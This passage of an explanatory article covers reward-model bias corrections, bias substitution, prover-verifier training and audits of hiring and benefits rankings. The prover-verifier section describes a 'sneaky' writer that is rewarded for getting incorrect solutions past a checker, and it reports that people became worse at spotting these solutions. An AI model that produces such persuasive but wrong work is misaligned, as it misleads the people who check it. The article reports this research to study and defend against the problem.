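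The reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same for all four models, so the test results are the same too. Measuring length after training doesn't help either, because length falls by 1 in all four. To tell the outcomes apart, the developer has to measure confidence and quality in the answers the model gives after training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that measurements of this kind, taken before and after the correction, are enough to distinguish the four.

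Tests based only on rankings also miss changes in the size of score differences. If a correction halves every difference, the reward model still ranks all answers in the same order, but training pushes only half as hard towards the better ones.

The proof shows that a good test result can't guarantee a good outcome, but tests can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study that compared ten reward models' accuracy on a fixed test with the results of using them. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward models were used to select the best of several answers and 0.61 when they were used to train a language model. The proof also assumes that the test answers come from somewhere other than the model being trained. With that model's own answers, a developer could estimate the outcome by giving more weight to the ones that training will favour, though this works badly if training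 favours answers that the model rarely gave before.

### What published corrections have reported

Lamparth and colleagues checked 30 published methods and found none with all the necessary measurements. Twelve had results showing better quality after selection or training, but no measurements of what happened to the other features. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting. The remaining thirteen had no quality measurements at that stage. Many of these methods may work well, but their published results can't rule out substitution.

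The five include the probe method, which improved quality for only four of five reward models when Lamparth and colleagues retested it. (Lamparth and Fein are authors of both papers.)

They also retested a method by Huang and colleagues that estimates how scores change with length across all answers and subtracts the trend. With answers to all questions pooled, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model chooses between answers to the same question, and the trend within a question can differ from the trend across questions, since some questions call for longer answers. Within a set of general questions, all four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before the correction. One reward model also became 3.6 points less accurate at picking solutions to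 mathematics problems.

Shinoda and colleagues tested the same method on FsfairX, where it replaced a bias towards style with a bias against it. Accuracy fell from 88% to 60% when the right answer was the more stylish one, and rose from 50% to 80% when it was the plainer one. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so the average alone would not have shown the reversal.

### How much to remove

If a feature is partly a sign of quality, removing all of its influence makes the scores less accurate. A question about the year of a treaty needs a one-word answer, but a comparison of two drugs for someone with kidney disease may need a page, and a fixed deduction for every word penalizes that necessary length. Structure can also be a sign of quality, because it can help readers.

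When a correction lowers quality, Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying it at several strengths between zero and full. If a weaker version gives better answers than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

In the employer's worked example, recruiters overvalued polish, so the model gave it a weight of 0.79 when it should have been 0.29. Subtracting the full 0.79 reduces the squared error about merit from 0.68 to 0.51, but subtracting only the excess 0.50 reduces it to 0.43. With the partial correction, applicants who had help one standard deviation below the mean still lose 0.25 points on average because of it. The full correction removes that penalty, and the employer has to decide how much accuracy to give up to remove it.

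Lamparth and colleagues also recommend that developers:

- use the corrected reward model to select answers or train a model, then measure quality by a method that doesn't share the reward model's criteria;
- track at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers;
- repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families;
- report how widely the scores are spread before and after the correction;
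- estimate the correction from more than one set of data, such as human and AI preferences, and see whether the outcome changes.

The hard part is getting an independent measure of quality. A developer who had one for every kind of answer would have little need for a reward model. Developers can use questions with known answers, as in the trivia test, but good results there may not carry over to advice or essays.

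The checks would also miss a model that became overconfident in half its answers and too timid in the other half, because they compare averages. They require the developer to class each feature as relevant or spurious, although length is often both, and they can show only that the features on the developer's list did not change. Substitution is defined very broadly, as a change in either direction. If a length penalty also made answers less sycophantic, that would count as contamination under the framework, even though users would presumably welcome it.

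### Training the writer to be checkable

All the corrections to reward models and scores require someone to name the unwanted feature. OpenAI's prover-verifier games of 2024 avoided this by training a writer and a checker in alternation. In each round, the checker, a small model, learned to predict which solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. The writer, a larger model, then wrote solutions in one of two roles. It was rewarded most for convincing the checker with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. The next checker's training data included solutions of both kinds. Because a checker that relies on polish will accept polished mistakes, this training should teach it to rely on something else.

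Kirchner and colleagues tried another version of the reward, which worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions had developed different styles, which let the checker tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

The size of the checker mattered too. Training worked when the checker had used about a thousandth of the writer's computing power, but became unstable when it had used only a ten-thousandth. With a checker as large as the writer, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow, although Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause.

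People given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as training went on. They also got worse at judging the sneaky ones, though this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method therefore makes deceptive solutions more convincing as well as making helpful ones clearer, and a developer has to keep the two apart.

In Kim and Lee's later version, the separate translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, and its solutions generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. Clarity improved little with a checker a third of the size.

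Both methods require problems with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for need or merit. A benefits office can still apply the idea by asking for details it can verify, such as the name of the court and the date of the hearing, as long as it helps applicants who can't find those details.

### If an employer stops rewarding polish

The research on bias substitution is about chatbots. Correcting a hiring model for polish could similarly lead it to give more weight to prestige or work history, though the chatbot research doesn't show that this happens.

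Suppose the recruiters in the worked example still overvalue polish, and the model's inputs also include the prestige of each applicant's university. Prestige is unrelated to merit here, but students at prestigious universities get more help with their applications. In the earlier notation, prestige = r + noise, where r is access to help and the noise has the same variance as r, 0.75.

When the model's inputs include polish, its weight on prestige is −0.25, because polish is less impressive in someone who probably had help. If the employer removes polish from the inputs and retrains the model on the same ratings, the weight on prestige becomes +0.25, because prestige now helps predict how much the recruiters liked each applicant's polish.

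An applicant who received one standard deviation less help than average loses 0.65 points when the model can use polish and 0.22 when it can't. Hiding polish therefore removes two-thirds of the disadvantage. The rest is tied to the name of a university, so an audit that then varied only the wording of applications would miss it and find no bias.

Work history could likewise take over, much as it did for the human employers on Freelancer.com. If polish stopped counting but matching the advertisement still did, applicants would ask their chatbots to match it more closely.

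### What an audit would have to measure

An audit of a corrected system should concentrate on the people whose treatment changes. The benefits office could run the old and new rankings on the same week's messages, then pick random samples of the people who moved into the urgent group and the people who moved out of it. Officials would phone them without knowing which sample each person belongs to. If the people who moved in are in greater need than those who moved out, the correction has helped. The office should also phone some people whom neither ranking put in the urgent group, because both rankings may miss the same cases.

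If 60% of those who moved in and 50% of those who moved out were in urgent need, the office would have to reach nearly 400 people in each sample by phone for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small office would need to collect cases over several months.

An employer can do the same with a supervised work sample, as long as the people who mark it don't see the applications.

The audit also has to cover features that the correction didn't target. For hiring, these include the prestige of universities and past employers, gaps in employment, the length of the work history, how complete the application is and how closely it matches the advertisement. Auditors can change some of these directly, for example by swapping the name of a university in an otherwise identical application. They should change one application at a time, keep the competing applications the same and compare the results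 with the background rate for unchanged applications.

Auditors can't easily swap a whole work history without changing the applicant's qualifications. Instead, they would have to compare applicants who did equally well on the work sample and see whether those with longer histories are still more likely to be selected. Simply comparing the shortlists from before and after the change would be misleading, because applicants with more experience may also be better qualified.

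The audit should confirm that relevant facts still change decisions. For example, adding an eviction date to a message or removing a required licence from an application should have a clear effect.

Finally, the auditors should repeat the work for different jobs or types of claim, and again some months later. The four models in the proof responded differently to the same correction, and different groups of applicants may too. A system that passes the audit on applications written before the change may fail once people have learned what it now rewards.
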